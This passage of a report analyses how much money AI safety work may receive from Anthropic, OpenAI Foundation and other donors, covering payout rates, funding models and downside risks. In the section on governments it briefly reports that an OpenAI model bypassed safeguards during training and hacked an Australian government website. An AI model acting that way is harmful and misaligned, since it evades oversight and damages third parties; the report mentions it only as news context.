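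Published payout rates for donor-advised funds also differ, partly because they divide grants by assets measured at different times. BriefGlance's *Vanguard Charitable Hits $3.9B Record Amid Donor-Advised Fund Boom* reports that these funds granted $64.9 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, held $326 billion, and had a payout rate of 25.3%. That rate is based on what the funds held a year earlier, before their assets grew by 27.5%. As a share of the $326 billion, the grants were only 20%. The choice of denominator makes a large difference when assets are growing quickly, as they may be in AI donors' accounts.

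Both versions probably overstate how much reaches charities. Bradach notes that many counts treat a transfer from one donor-advised fund to another as a grant. The DAF Research Collaborative's *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024) found that the average account paid out 18%, but the median paid out only 9%, and 22% made no grants in three years. Bradach reports that some observers think the largest accounts pay out the most slowly. If that is right, the median may be a better guide to the accounts of newly rich AI employees than the 20% that Berger cited.

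Large foundations can also be slow to spend. *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (Arcot, 2026) reports that US foundations pay out close to 7% on average, but 17 of the 40 largest averaged less than 5% over five years. The OpenAI Foundation is larger than any of them and is not required to pay out at least 5%, although Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation and have to do so.

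Ransohoff's single 10% rate therefore covers three quite different kinds of donor. The table applies the rate of a similar group to each pool and values the pools using Anthropic's listing price and OpenAI's latest valuation.

| Pool | Value | Rate of a similar group | Grants a year at that rate | Grants a year at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $275bn | 5%, the minimum for private foundations | $13.8bn | $27.5bn |
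| Anthropic founders' pledge | $111bn | 1.2% of their full $139bn, like other very rich households | $1.7bn | $11.1bn |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the match | $66bn | 20%, like donor-advised funds as a whole | $13.2bn | $6.6bn |
| Total | $452bn | | $28.7bn | $45.2bn |

On this basis, the pools would provide about $29 billion a year for all causes. The total falls to $21 billion if the employees' accounts pay out 9%, the median account's rate. If the OpenAI Foundation's giving also stays at $1 billion a year, the total is under $9 billion. A 10% payout is possible, but most of these donors would have to give unusually fast.

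### Why AI donors might give faster

Reich also argued that the estimate could be far too low, because if the donors expect AI to bring a world of abundance within 10 or 20 years, they should spend before then, while charity has more problems to solve. Worry about a catastrophe before then gives them another reason to spend soon. Ransohoff uses a similar argument for her 15% rate.

A donor can use her AI timeline to set a payout rate. If she spends everything in equal yearly amounts over ten years, she gives 10% of the starting sum each year if the money does not grow, or about 16% if it earns 10% a year. Over five years, the figures are 20% and 26%. A donor who expects transformative AI within a decade and wants nothing left by then would give faster than in Ransohoff's base case and much faster than most foundations do.

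Belief alone may not be enough, since giving away a lot of money takes time. Bradach writes that most philanthropists spend at most a day a week on it, and that major donors commonly insist on approving grants as small as $10,000. The few who give away much of their wealth, such as Bill Gates, work on it nearly full time, but Anthropic's founders have a company to run. Reich expects many of its employees to be tempted to put their money in a donor-advised fund while they learn about philanthropy, which could take years.

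Giving the money to an existing grantmaker would be faster. Reich says that wealthy donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He thinks organisations such as Coefficient Giving could let them do all three. Berger expects new donors to defer somewhat to existing organisations, but for well under half of the money. A donor trying to predict payouts might watch how many Anthropic employees hire advisers or join shared funds in 2027, since those choices will come before most of the grants.

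Short timelines can also be a reason to delay giving. A donor who expects AI to transform the economy soon may expect AI shares to rise a great deal first and want to hold them until they do. So the donors with the shortest timelines may not have the highest payout rates.

### Chuzeville's model of AI safety funding

Chuzeville's July 2026 model applies the whole chain of factors to AI safety. It presents scenarios, not a forecast, and its base case includes a sudden jump.

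| Year | Money available for AI safety | Money the field can use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22bn | no figure |
| 2027 | $0.41bn | no figure |
| 2028 | $6.84bn | $0.92bn |
| 2033 | about $6.84bn | at least $6.84bn |
| 2035 | about $6.84bn | $14.86bn |

Funding rises nearly seventeenfold between 2027 and 2028, because in the model both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can sell many more shares that year. It then stays roughly flat. The field's capacity to absorb money grows more gradually, from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035, or almost 50% a year. As a result, about $20 billion in excess funding accumulates between 2028 and 2032, and donors would have to hold it, spread it over several years or spend it on building capacity.

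In the model, Anthropic's founders give more to AI safety than the OpenAI Foundation does, despite having less money. The founders have $78.3 billion and give $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of it. The foundation has $221.5 billion and gives $3.17 billion, or 1.4%. Each dollar the founders hold therefore adds more than three times as much to yearly AI safety spending, so a mistake about what the founders will do affects the projection more than a mistake about the foundation. Each percentage point of Anthropic that the founders own adds $326 million a year. Dividing their $3.68 billion by that figure gives an ownership share of about 11.3%, higher than the 9.3% they now hold.

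If the model used November's values for the pools and everything else stayed the same, the founders' yearly giving would rise to $5.2 billion and the foundation's to $3.9 billion, for a total of about $9.2 billion. The foundation's figure looks optimistic, because Manifund expects the foundation to give AI safety only $250 million in 2026.

The founders supply about 61% of the money in the pessimistic case and 54% in the base case, but the OpenAI Foundation supplies about 57% in the optimistic case. Grantees that expect a boom should therefore pay more attention to the foundation's priorities than those that expect a weak market.

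The model's 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion for the whole field is too low. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and Manifund's total for thirteen funders was about $566 million. Chuzeville uses a strict definition of AI safety, which may explain some of the gap. But the model's figure of $0.41 billion for 2027 is hard to defend under any definition, because Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

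Correcting the baseline makes the projected increase much smaller. If the field receives $1.6 billion in 2026, its funding would have to roughly double each year to reach $6.84 billion in 2028. That would be very fast, but no faster than Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown since 2024.

The model's estimate that the field can use $0.92 billion well in 2028 also looks too low. Funders expect to give about $1.6 billion to $1.85 billion in 2026, around twice that amount. They may be overfunding the field, and some of their commitments cover several years of work. But in the model, usable money in 2028 is 4.2 times the 2025 level. Applying that ratio to Manifund's 2025 figure of $566 million gives $2.4 billion. The $20 billion backlog would then be smaller too.

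The model also leaves out a lot of money. Its yearly flow includes only two new sources, the founders and the OpenAI Foundation. It counts Anthropic employees' money in total assets, at a cautious $10.9 billion, but not in the yearly flow. It also omits the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist yet. If employees begin giving after spring 2027, as the lock-up allows, and the founders follow over the next year, funding will probably climb over two or three years rather than jump in one.

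Chuzeville warns readers not to be reassured when the model's results match other estimates. If the employees' pool were $60 billion, as in Ransohoff's essay, the model's total assets would be $359.8 billion, close to her $370 billion. But her $37 billion a year is for all causes, and the model's $6.84 billion for AI safety depends on later factors that she did not estimate.

### The estimate that 7% of Anthropic will fund good AI safety work

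The July 2026 tally that put this year's giving at $1.6 billion came with an estimate of the fraction of Anthropic's total value that will eventually pay for good AI safety work, whoever owns the shares now.

| Who owns the shares | Share of Anthropic | Fraction that will fund good AI safety work | Share of Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
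| Investors | 65% | 3.5% (AI safety philanthropists hold 5% and will donate 70% of that well) | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.5% |

The author rounds the total down to 7% and calls the inputs quick guesses. At a value of $1.5 trillion, 7% is $105 billion. Paying out 10% of that wealth each year would come to about $10.5 billion. That figure is higher than Chuzeville's base case, even though it leaves out OpenAI.

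The staff line is the largest, at 3.5% of Anthropic's value, and the listing documents suggest it is too high. The author assumes that staff have pledged 65% of their equity, which would be about 16% of the company, or $244 billion. But the pledges and the company match are worth about $66 billion at the listing price, or 4.4% of the company. To reach 3.5%, about four fifths of that money would have to go to good AI safety work. The author's figures imply that only about a fifth of pledged staff money will (14% out of 65%). Applying that fraction to the $66 billion cuts the staff line to about 1%.

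With that change and the founders' actual 9.3% ownership, the total falls from 7.5% to about 4.8%, or $72 billion. A 10% payout would be $7.2 billion a year. Staff could supply more if they have already donated many shares that aren't counted in the $66 billion.

The investor line is harder to check. It implies that AI safety philanthropists own more than 3% of Anthropic, worth about $49 billion. This probably includes Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake, whose size is unknown.

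The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as "good", because it includes only work that its author thinks is valuable. One critic expects most Anthropic donors to fund the kind of safety research that AI companies already do, rather than efforts to pause AI development, which the critic thinks are more useful. Someone who agrees might lower the founders' 17% to 5%, which would cut their contribution to the estimate from about $24 billion to $7 billion without changing how much they give.

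## Whether growing public concern brings new donors

The projections above rely on people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. Another reason to expect growth is that more people will worry about AI as it becomes more powerful, and some of them will pay to make it safer. These donors could come from any industry, and their giving would depend less on Anthropic's share price.

Growing public concern could lead people who have never funded AI safety to start, and existing donors to spend faster. Governments and AI companies could also pay for work that philanthropists would otherwise have funded. These changes matter differently to a donor deciding when to give. A new donor adds money to the field, while an existing donor who spends $1 billion this year instead of over five years has less left for later. If a government takes over a charity's work, the charity's donors can fund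 something else.

### After *Superintelligence* and ChatGPT

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that machines much more intelligent than people could escape human control. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on AI risks. The whole field had spent $1.75 million the year before. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also began making AI grants in 2015. It is hard to know how much the book influenced either decision, but these years are the best evidence that attention can bring in important donors.

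Musk's gift did not provide lasting income. Farquhar explains in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) that the institute's grants led to growth in small technical projects in 2016. He assumed that grantees would spend 37% of the money that year and 31% the next, and he warned that funding might drop sharply when a round of academic grants ended in 2018.

Musk also gave about $46 million of the $137 million that OpenAI received in donations in its first four years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, which appealed to researchers who feared existential risks from AI. It restructured in 2019 to raise commercial investment, and it now builds some of the most powerful AI models. Many people in AI safety would say Musk's donations made the problem worse.

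ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew far more attention to AI, but funding did not rise at first. FTX collapsed the same month. In July 2023, McAleese estimated that the main funders would give AI safety about 30% less that year than in 2022, though others thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. Longview Philanthropy noticed more interest among donors, which a very rough estimate at the time suggested would bring an extra $20 million to $100 million in 2024. SFF, then the second-largest funder, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, according to Manifund.

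Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, still predicted in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* (December 2024) that more donors would enter as AI safety became mainstream. He thought the most pressing funding gaps would probably be better covered in a couple of years. These gaps included groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding, such as Republican-leaning think tanks. He guessed that such groups had access to only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money.

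Two years later, the field has much more money, but new donors have supplied little of it. Todd's example of a new donor was the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. It had announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems not to have arrived. On the strict July tally, funders other than Coefficient Giving still provide only 25% of the total. But the total is much larger now, so the groups Todd had in mind may well be better off.

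### How much of the 2026 growth came from new donors

Manifund's figures show giving rising by about $1.29 billion between 2025 and 2026. The table breaks down that increase by its apparent source.

| Source of the extra money | Increase | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly established donors: Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic, SFF, Lightcone Commons and four smaller funders | $761m | 59% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 19% |
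| Donors who are mostly not named: Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $165m | 13% |
| Newer funders: Astralis and GTR | $110m | 9% |

Coefficient Giving accounts for $591 million of the growth, or 46%. SFF's increase comes entirely from Moskovitz, since Tallinn gave about as much as in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is a new funder, but its money comes from OpenAI's rising value, not from a newly concerned donor.

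The 9% in the last row is probably too low for new donors as a whole, because some of them give through established organisations. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. This was about a fifth of its giving to all causes. If a fifth of its extra AI safety money in 2026 also comes from other donors, they would supply $118 million of the increase. Adding the last two rows of the table brings the total to $393 million, or 31% of the growth. This estimate is generous because some of these donors were already giving to AI safety.

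Manifund reached a similar conclusion in July. It found that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

The growth therefore came mostly from existing donors spending faster, and public concern was not their main reason. Coefficient Giving says it sped up because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it wants the field to be ready for new donors. It also has more money to spend. GiveWell (2025), a charity evaluator that Coefficient Giving supports, cites Good Ventures' larger assets and its wish to spend them more quickly. Worry about AI cannot easily explain why Coefficient Giving's funding for global health grew too. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) reports that it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from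 $175 million to $1 billion.

Some of this year's growth is therefore a bet that new donors will come. If they don't, Coefficient Giving will have helped build organisations that need more money than the remaining donors want to give.

Announcements can make the donor base look broader than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. But a single Coefficient Giving grant, listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, was for $28.7 million over three years, or about 95% of $30 million.

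Smaller donors have not made up the difference either. Giving on Manifund's open platform will probably rise by only about $2 million this year. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that it funds frontier AI projects because the risks "are no longer hypothetical". Its global catastrophic risks fund directed just over $1 million to these projects in the first half of the year.

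### The appeal for more funders and the response

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) said that Coefficient Giving could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Some of these grants would go to groups that Good Ventures did not want to fund. Others would go to policy groups that gain influence from having suitable donors, such as a group working on European policy whose funders are recognisably European.

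The claim is plausible, but Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit co-funders, and it made the estimate before its own AI safety giving nearly tripled. Some of the best opportunities may have been funded since then.

Several newer funders fit the description. Astralis has British and Swedish branches and supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia. Jan Beckers's foundation in Berlin has funded the field since 2023 and launched the GTR fund in September 2026. But neither funder's plans suggest that spending will keep doubling. Astralis's goal for 2027 is $100 million, the same as its target for this year, and Beckers's €50 million commitment could take seven years to spend.

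The appeal also compared AI safety with climate change, which received $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. If AI safety receives $1.6 billion this year, the 2023 climate total is only about 6 to 9 times as large. Climate giving is a useful guide to how much a widely shared worry can raise, although climate change has had decades to attract donors.

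### Governments and companies

Public money can arrive suddenly after something goes wrong. The AI Security Institute tests powerful AI models before companies release them. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the UK's technology department planned to cut the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £60 million and hold it there until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). A year later, the government promised it another £120 million. If the new money covers the same four years as the £240 million already planned, it raises the institute's budget by half.

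The increase followed several alarming incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Britain announced the new funding two days later.

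Even so, the institute's budget would average about £90 million ($120 million) a year, which is less than a tenth of what philanthropists give to AI safety. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the wider AI security package at more than £415 million, but most of that is for biosecurity and cyber defence. Donors who fund those areas have more reason to look for gaps elsewhere than donors who fund research on keeping AI under human control.

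Government money does not always replace philanthropy. In Smith's interview, Berger said that government institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy could build technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate. Regulators could later hire the people donors had supported. If he is right, a larger government programme could make earlier grants for training more valuable.

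Companies are also supporting more safety work, often with computing power instead of cash. The chip company Nvidia has committed computing it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million of model credits and access to the UK's new biosecurity initiative. This support could replace charitable funding for experiments, but not for the salaries of most researchers or advocates.

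A group that might advise regulators to block a company's model has good reason to refuse that company's money. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Company support is therefore most likely to replace donors' money in technical research and least likely to replace it in policy work that could restrain the companies.

### Would later money do less good or more?

If growing concern brings more money, a dollar given later will probably do less good. Suppose an outside donor can find grants today that are three times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, but new donors will eliminate that advantage within two years. If she waits two years, she would need to triple her money to do as much good, a return of 73% a year. At the low end of Coefficient Giving's range, where grants are twice as cost-effective, she would need 41% a year.

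This is a reason to give early to neglected work, especially work that takes time to build up. Giving now to a project that new donors would have started funding in 2028 anyway gains two years of work, but the gift could make a much larger difference if nobody else would ever have funded the project.

But concern can also make governments willing to pass laws they would previously have rejected. Money given then could do more good, and a donor who had already spent everything would miss the opportunity. Coefficient Giving wrote in its appeal that AI progress had increased political appetite for advocacy and led to many promising new projects.

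Whether a donor should keep a reserve depends on how likely a policy opening is and how much it would multiply the value of a dollar. Suppose that in two years a dollar will do three times as much good as today if there is an opening, but only half as much if there isn't, because of new donors. If the reserve earns nothing in the meantime, a donor should keep it if she thinks the chance of an opening is above 20%, since 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If an opening would only double the value of a dollar, the chance must be above one in three.

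The British budget provides some evidence for both strategies. The government found new money for the AI Security Institute after a series of incidents, so there was a political opening. But techUK, which represents technology companies, had already asked for more funding for the institute in its budget submission. A group that started hiring policy staff after the websites went down would have been too late. A donor who expects openings like this should probably pay for policy staff now and keep a smaller reserve for campaigns.

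Public attention does not reliably lead to regulation, either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that by February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, the Trump administration was rolling back early federal AI rules. A donor who had saved money to support new federal rules could have found fewer opportunities than before.

### What newly concerned donors want to fund

People worry about AI for many reasons, most of which have little to do with losing control of it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford and MacArthur. Its members plan to spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. That averages $100 million a year, nearly as much as the $110 million Astralis and GTR expect to give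 in 2026. But little of it seems likely to go to AI safety as earlier donors understand it.

Governments have similarly broad concerns. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes the chancellor, John Healey, as saying he shares working people's concerns, and it promises £10 million a year to study AI's effects on jobs. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience includes both model safety and AI's effects on young people.

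A forecast based on public concern should therefore assume that a smaller share of donations goes to AI safety than a forecast based on existing AI safety donors would. If new donors gave $1 billion a year to AI-related causes and 20% went to AI safety, the field would gain $200 million a year, about an eighth of what it receives now. The share could be much higher among donors who take advice from specialists. Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 significant AI safety donors in October 2025, and Longview recommends grants to many others. Beckers's fund supports work on loss of control, cybersecurity and international agreements, similar to the work established funders support.

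## Why spending could fall instead

Nearly all of these projections show spending rising. Donors were about as confident of growth in 2021 and early 2022, when effective altruism had two very rich backers and expected more. By the end of 2022, one was bankrupt and the other had lost a large part of its wealth.

### The 2021 estimate and what became of it

Donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruism across all causes as of July 2021, according to Benjamin Todd's tally in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). He estimated that the total had grown by about 37% a year since 2015. The last column of the table gives a rough value for November 2022, assuming the smaller pools held steady.

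| Donors | July 2021 | How Todd reached the figure | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $22.5bn | 90% of Moskovitz's estimated fortune | about $13bn |
| FTX's founders | $16.5bn | Mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's stake in his cryptocurrency exchange | close to nothing |
| GiveWell's other donors | $3.3bn | Their yearly gifts, valued as a lump sum | $3.3bn |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2bn | A guess | $2bn |
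| Everyone else | $1.8bn | Mostly pledges, heavily discounted | $1.8bn |
| Total | $46.1bn | | about $20bn |

Another sixteen months of growth at 37% a year would have brought the total to $70 billion, but Todd had warned against relying on that growth. He wrote that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, that its founders could not sell much of their stake without crashing the price, and that technology shares and cryptocurrencies were fairly likely to fall in the short term. In a later talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said the figures could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and the actual outcome fell within that range.

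Donors were giving about $420 million a year at the time, just over 1% of the pool. Most of what disappeared in 2022 was therefore money people expected to receive later, and some had already made plans for it.

### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022. It promised at least $100 million in grants that year and said it could in principle give up to $1 billion (Marginal Revolution, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). It asked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *EA and the current funding situation*, the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped run the fund, cited an estimate of $24 billion for Bankman-Fried's wealth and noted that crypto assets are volatile and hard to value. By mid-2022, the money available to effective altruism was close to $50 billion, according to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*.

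The Future Fund had made about $100 million of grants when FTX failed in November, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *future fund*. The fund's staff resigned and said it would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

Charities also risked losing money they had already received. After a bankruptcy, the people managing the company's estate can try to recover money it gave away beforehand, to repay customers and other creditors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that this happened with Future Fund grants. A charity could lose the second half of a grant and also have to return the first half, which it might already have spent on salaries.

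Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its main donors had become poorer as well. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen by about three quarters from their 2021 peak. Bloomberg estimated Moskovitz's wealth at $11.3 billion, which he said was about right except that it missed roughly $3 billion in foundation assets. The couple therefore had about $14.3 billion, 43% less than Forbes's 2021 estimate of $25 billion.

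The shortage began before FTX failed. In July 2022, GiveWell (2022) announced that it no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective projects it found, although six months earlier it had more than it could spend.

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, set out its response in *some comments on recent ftx related events*. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism for about a month. It kept its existing promises and paid to prevent costly disruption at its main grantees. It also planned to raise its standard for funding proposals because it had less capital and expected applications from groups that had relied on FTX.

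Readers of the post disagreed about how much of the FTX-funded work to rescue. One argued that the people, the ideas and the earlier vetting were still there, so each remaining dollar should do an unusual amount of good. Another replied that FTX's support didn't prove the work was good, and that three months of exit funding might be enough for people to find other work.

The shortage lasted well into 2023. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that Jaan Tallinn largely paid for, received about 600 applications and could fund only a small fraction of them. In July, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers used to be short of good projects and were now short of money. Some people had left secure jobs in 2022 to start AI safety groups and were now competing for less money.

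Pessimistic forecasts have also been wrong. In April 2023 GiveWell expected Open Philanthropy's support to drop from $251 million in 2023 to $71 million in 2025. Support did fall, but three years after the forecast Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $1 billion to GiveWell. A charity that had permanently closed programmes because of the forecast would have regretted it.

### How far Anthropic differs from FTX

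Anthropic sells a product that many companies pay for, and unlike FTX, it has not been accused of taking its customers' deposits. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. He is probably right, so a gift from an Anthropic employee is much safer for a charity than one from FTX was. Once the charity has sold the shares, it keeps the money even if their price later crashes.

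Revenue does much less to protect money that donors have yet to give. On 20 November, Anthropic's value was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). If investors paid only 10 times sales, and sales stayed the same, the shares would lose three quarters of their value, and those intended for charity would be worth about $65 billion, down from $261 billion at that day's price. Anthropic could avoid the loss by quadrupling its sales. Kaush Amin of US Bank, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), said the valuation "assumes years of rapid growth".

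Meta is a better comparison than FTX. It had plenty of revenue in 2022, but its shares still fell by three quarters. They later recovered, unlike FTX's, and Good Ventures can now give more than before. But a charity with six months of savings could not have waited for the recovery.

### Two companies whose values move together

Most of the expected money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's shares fell 8.8% on their second day of trading (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut*). At one point that day they were 25% below the previous day's high (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). Other AI shares fell at the same time. Nvidia lost about 6%, Meta nearly 3%, and the chip companies AMD and Marvell more than 8% each.

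The share price swung even more over the next two weeks. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. The Anthropic-related pools contain about 2.99 billion shares, so their value rose from $221 billion to $365 billion in eight days. Assets this volatile are a poor basis for a charity's budget, whichever price turns out to be more accurate.

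A fall in AI shares would affect several funders at once. Moskovitz and Tuna's former Anthropic stake would lose value along with the founders' and employees' shares, and the OpenAI Foundation would probably lose a lot too. The foundation's wealth looks steadier than Anthropic's partly because OpenAI is private, so its value appears to change only when it raises money. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* mentions a report that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion in its latest round.

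The two companies are also rivals, so one could gain what the other loses. That would protect total philanthropic wealth better than funding for AI safety, because Chuzeville's model uses a yearly giving rate of 4.7% for the founders' pledge and only 1.4% for the OpenAI Foundation. If $50 billion moved from the pledge to the foundation, the field would lose about $1.6 billion a year at those rates, roughly what it receives now.

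A crash in AI shares would matter less than it seems if slower AI progress caused it, because the world would then have more time to make AI safe. But investors in November were worried about slow returns on AI spending, political obstacles to building data centres, and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, none of which would make existing AI systems any safer.

### Why donors might hold something else

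In 2021, Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested that donors choose investments whose value did not depend on the same things as other donors' wealth, so that they would have money when the others didn't. At the time, this meant avoiding cryptocurrency and large US technology companies. Few donors seem to have followed this advice.

Suppose AI shares are equally likely to double or fall by 75%, and all other AI safety funding moves with them. A donor can keep $1 million in AI shares or hold it in cash. The shares have the higher expected value, $1.125 million. Which choice does more good depends on how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as the field's total funding rises.

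| If the field's funding quadruples, a dollar does | Good done by AI shares | Good done by cash |
|---|---|---|
| As much as before | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Half as much | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| A quarter as much | 1.00 | 2.25 |

The figures are averages over the two outcomes, and 1.00 is the good that $1 million does today. In the last row, which uses Carol N's share rule, cash does more than twice as much good because each dollar is worth four times as much after a crash. This probably exaggerates the advantage. Large grantmakers can draw on savings in a bad year, so funding would not fall as far as share prices. But cash also does more good in the middle row, where the assumption is much milder.

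Many Anthropic employees have preferred to keep their shares. Before the listing, buyers reportedly had trouble finding staff who would sell, and those who held on have done very well. Employees may also know more about the company than outside investors do. But most individual US stocks since 1926 have returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and about 4% of companies account for the whole market's net gain. An employee whose salary, savings and planned donations all depend on one company could lose all three at once.

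Selling early is also hard in practice. According to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*, the shares that insiders could sell from the first day may have helped push the price down in November, and the next release of shares is on 15 December. Investors also watch what the founders do, and CNA lists share sales by Dario and Daniela Amodei among the causes of November's fall. The founders may transfer far more shares in spring 2027, and selling them all at once would presumably lower the price much more.

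Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 share index on 18 December, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds could buy as much as 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Most of that demand would occur only once, so a donor who can sell this winter may find buyers more easily than one who waits until everybody's lock-up has ended.

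### Promises that donors may not keep

Todd assumed that 80% of the money pledged through Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income, would never arrive. He counted only 25% of the $3.1 billion that entrepreneurs had promised through Founders Pledge. He made no similar deduction for FTX's founders, who then gave almost nothing.

The Anthropic founders' pledges, the employee pledges and the match come to $177 billion at the listing price. If only 25% arrived, charities would get $44 billion. That percentage is probably too low, because Todd's percentages were guesses about other groups and the match encourages Anthropic's employees to give. Still, counting the founders' pledges at full value means assuming that all seven founders will fulfill them.

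Donors can also stop caring about a cause, which effective altruists call value drift. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that it has already happened to some of the movement's leading figures. An Anthropic founder might keep the pledge in full but give all the money to medical research, so AI safety would lose funding even though total charitable giving stayed the same.

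The Anthropic donors seem more likely to delay their pledged gifts than to refuse to make them. Technology billionaires have usually turned to philanthropy long after their companies went public, and often only when they retired. The Gates Foundation took its present form in 2000, 14 years after Microsoft's listing. If Anthropic's founders waited as long, their large grants would start in 2040. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg began around the time of Facebook's listing, so the pattern may be changing. David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, expects the Anthropic donors to follow through eventually, but says that the very rich often give modestly at first. For a donor who thinks the next ten years will decide how AI turns out, money that arrives in 2040 would come too late to help much.

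Some groups could lose income even if the new money arrives on time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not accept money from AI companies or their executives. If Coefficient Giving spent less because Anthropic's founders were spending more, METR could not replace any funding it lost with money from the founders.

### Spending down

Spending can also fall because a donor follows through on a plan to give away their fortune. Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away nearly all of theirs within their lifetimes. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) put their giving at around $700 million a year. Coefficient Giving now plans to give $2 billion in 2026, and that money will not be available to give in 2032.

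As an illustration, take a fund with $10 billion that earns 7% a year and grants $2 billion at the end of each year.

| Year | At the start | After growth | Grants | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00bn | $10.70bn | $2.00bn | $8.70bn |
| 2 | $8.70bn | $9.31bn | $2.00bn | $7.31bn |
| 3 | $7.31bn | $7.82bn | $2.00bn | $5.82bn |
| 4 | $5.82bn | $6.23bn | $2.00bn | $4.23bn |
| 5 | $4.23bn | $4.52bn | $2.00bn | $2.52bn |
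| 6 | $2.52bn | $2.70bn | $2.00bn | $0.70bn |
| 7 | $0.70bn | $0.75bn | $0.75bn | $0 |

The fund makes six full payments and then runs out. Grants stay at $2 billion a year while the assets shrink, so grantees would notice nothing unusual until the seventh year. If the investments lost 40% at the start, the money would last only about three and a half years. The fund would need $28.6 billion, earning 7% a year, to pay $2 billion a year forever.

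This example is illustrative and does not show Good Ventures' actual finances. It leaves out the rest of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, their former Anthropic stake, and Coefficient Giving's other donors. It also assumes that spending stays at $2 billion, even though the 2026 figure includes a one-off global health gift. The couple's money will probably last much longer than in the example.

A fund can make the end less abrupt by granting a fixed share of its assets. At 20% a year, the same fund would grant $2.14 billion in the first year and $0.84 billion in the seventh. Grantees would get less in most years, but they would know the decline was coming and could look for other donors.

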